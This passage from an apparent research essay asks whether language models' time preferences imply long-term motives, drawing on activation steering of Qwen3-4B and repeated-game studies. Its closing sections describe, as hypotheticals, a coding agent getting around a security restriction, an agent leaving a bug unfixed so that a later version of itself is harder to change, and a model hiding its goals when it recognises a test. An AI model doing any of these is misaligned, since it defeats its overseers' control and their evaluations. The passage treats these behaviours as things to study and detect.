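A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called *activations*. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers that determine whether Qwen3-4B favours the short or the long term. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. The best probe, at layer 26, distinguished short-term from long-term cases with 99.2% accuracy.

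A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested what affected the choice by copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checking whether the preference changed. They also used methods that estimate each component's influence. The results pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, with an especially strong effect from the part of layer 24 that moves information between words.

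Prompts that mentioned periods from seconds to centuries produced activations arranged roughly in order of length. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this ordering was reduced to a preference for either the short-term or the long-term option. Prompts that mentioned no period ended up in the same arrangement.

The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations. At layer 22, this made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times higher. Subtracting the pattern made short-term answers more likely. When the model wrote freely, steering shifted its text between long-range strategy and dealing with the most urgent problem first. Steering was less effective at layer 26, even though the probe worked best there, and strong enough steering at any layer degraded the text.

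Language models lack an editable discount factor, but the steering pattern is a rough substitute, since it changed the model's preference without retraining. The experiment would count strongly against the argument that long-term ability brings long-term motives only if it also showed that a model steered towards the short term could still reason about distant effects as well as before.

All of this evidence on layers and steering comes from one model with about four billion parameters, and most of it from one kind of financial choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering evidence suggestive. They could also read an unrelated property, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, from many of the same layers, so those layers aren't specific to time. Still, in the one model where researchers have traced a temporal preference this closely, they could change that preference without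 changing how long the model could last.

### Changing the chance that a game will end

A closer test of the chain, like the one that came out of the forum debate about discounting, would vary how long something is likely to last and measure whether patience changes with it. Researchers can run a milder version with repeated games by varying the chance that the game will end.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models played against each other and against simple programmed strategies. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. Before every move, the prompt included the chance that the game would end after that round and an instruction to maximise total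 score.

The payoffs match the earlier example of an agent that could cheat the people it worked with, where honesty was worthwhile only if γ was at least 0.5. For a time-neutral player, the chance of another round takes the place of γ. If its partner never forgives a defection, such a player should therefore cooperate when the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, and defect when the chance is 75%.

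| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less when another round was less likely, as the theory predicts, and its cooperation collapsed once the chance of another round was below 50%. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated most when another round was least likely. Among older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47% as the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

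After each of the first four phases of the tournaments, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Gemini's 2% cooperation rate therefore reflects its opponents as well as the short future, because in the last two phases it met only its own copies and a strategy that always opens by defecting.

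The models also gave a short reason for each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models read a tenth of these reasons, about 3,200, and label any mention of how long the game might last. They report such mentions in 94% of Gemini's reasons and 76% of OpenAI's, but their counts for the separate conditions add up to lower figures, about 70% and 58%. At a 75% chance of ending, the labels show mentions in 146 of 148 Gemini reasons and three of ten OpenAI reasons, though ten is too few to conclude much.

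A model could mention the horizon and still not use it properly. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end and then chose to cooperate to build trust for later rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning drives the decisions, because the two model families reason and play differently. That is plausible for Gemini, but a written reason can accompany a choice without causing it.

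The experiment gives the chain limited support. One model treated a longer expected future as a reason to give up points now, but it was discounting for uncertainty, as a time-neutral player should, and its instructions were to maximise the total score. Even in the longest condition, the game would last about ten rounds on average, and the program stopped every game at 30. The researchers also ran each of the main conditions only once, with small, inexpensive models, so the modest difference between 10% and 25% could be partly due to chance.

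### Later games with longer or shorter futures

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) controlled the players' past more tightly by giving models the same scripted record of a game and asking for a single move. One version of the prompt said this was the final round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said the move would be visible in future rounds, and told the model to maximise its points over the long run. For a time-neutral player, a 99% chance of continuing gives an effective horizon of 69 rounds, compared with none in a final round.

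The researchers tested seven families of small models at three stages of training, in seven games. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint from 44% to 59%. In a game where players pay into a common pool, it made almost no difference. Contributions were at 74% in a final round and 73% otherwise, even though keeping the money always earns more in the final round.

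In another game, two players each claim a sum, and the one who claims less gets a bonus. Both do better if both claim a lot. With more rounds to come, the models' average claim fell from 53 to 41 on a scale of 0 to 100. The same statement about the future made models more restrained in one game and more inclined to undercut each other in another, so it didn't act like a general increase in patience. The two prompts also differed in more than the chance of another round, so the effect can't be traced to a particular part of the wording.

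The effect in the resource game was also larger in models with more training. It was 6 percentage points in models that had only learned to predict text, 14 points after training on example answers, and 25 points after further training on preferences or rewards, though the last effect varied a lot between model families. Models from all three stages ran as the same kind of software and got the same prompts, so the gap suggests that a model's sensitivity to a stated future depends partly on how developers trained it.

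*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a post-trained model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end. Smaller models and models without post-training didn't respond to the difference. None of the models worked backwards from a known last round to choose earlier moves. The paper interprets the larger model's behaviour as a learned association between open-ended games and cooperation, not a calculation of the value of future rounds. If so, the model is following a rule of thumb that looks far-sighted, like the warehouse robot's recharging.

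*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that language models cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the chance of another round, although that chance strongly affects how people play. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), most models scored best in a trust game with an expected length of about 13 rounds, while longer games helped some models and hurt others. *CoopEval* (2026) found that mechanisms based on players' reputations worked better when future rounds were less likely, although theory predicts the reverse.

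Small details of the set-up can change what such an experiment measures. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own analysis, which compared the models with players who know when a game will end. Under the standard theory, such players should defect in every round. Every game ran for 15 rounds, but the prompts did not include this information. The models cooperated 89 to 95% of the time right up to round 15. That would have been a failure to plan if they had known the last round was coming, but it can be sensible for a player who expects the game to continue.

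### Persistence within a task

In all of these games, a model that follows an instruction to maximise its total score should look ahead to the end of the game and has no reason to look further. The same caution applies to agents that work on long tasks. A coding agent might spend ten hours on a bug, retry a command after every failure, and leave notes so that it can continue the next day. It might even get around a security restriction. This persistence can be dangerous, but all of it could serve a goal that ends when the bug is fixed.

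An agent would give better evidence of a beyond-episode goal if, without being told to, it gave up some success on its task to cause an effect after the task ended. For example, the coding agent might leave the bug unfixed and use the time to make a later version of itself harder to change. Researchers would need to see similar choices in several settings, since one odd action could be a mistake or a misunderstood instruction. A lack of such choices would be weaker evidence against such a goal, because a model that recognises a test may hide its goals.

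The experiments above varied the length of a game, the date of a payment or the role a model had to play. They didn't test whether the prospect of a long life makes a model care more about the far future. To test this, researchers could tell one copy of a model that its operators will delete it tonight and another that they will keep it running for 1,000 years, then ask both how a charity should divide its money between this year and the year 2500. If the prospect of a long life does make the model care more about the far future, the second copy should advise setting aside more for 2500. If the model cares only about the charity's aims, both copies should give the same advice.

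A difference between the two copies would still be hard to interpret. Some models in Mazyaki and colleagues' study gave more patient answers in the role of finance minister, so a model told that it will run for 1,000 years might just be playing a long-lived character. It might also disbelieve the claim, with good reason, because developers routinely replace their models and none of the systems in these studies had a real prospect of running indefinitely. Researchers could reduce the role-playing by putting the information somewhere less prominent, such as a maintenance schedule that the agent reads during other work, and by measuring how it spends a real budget instead of asking its preferences.
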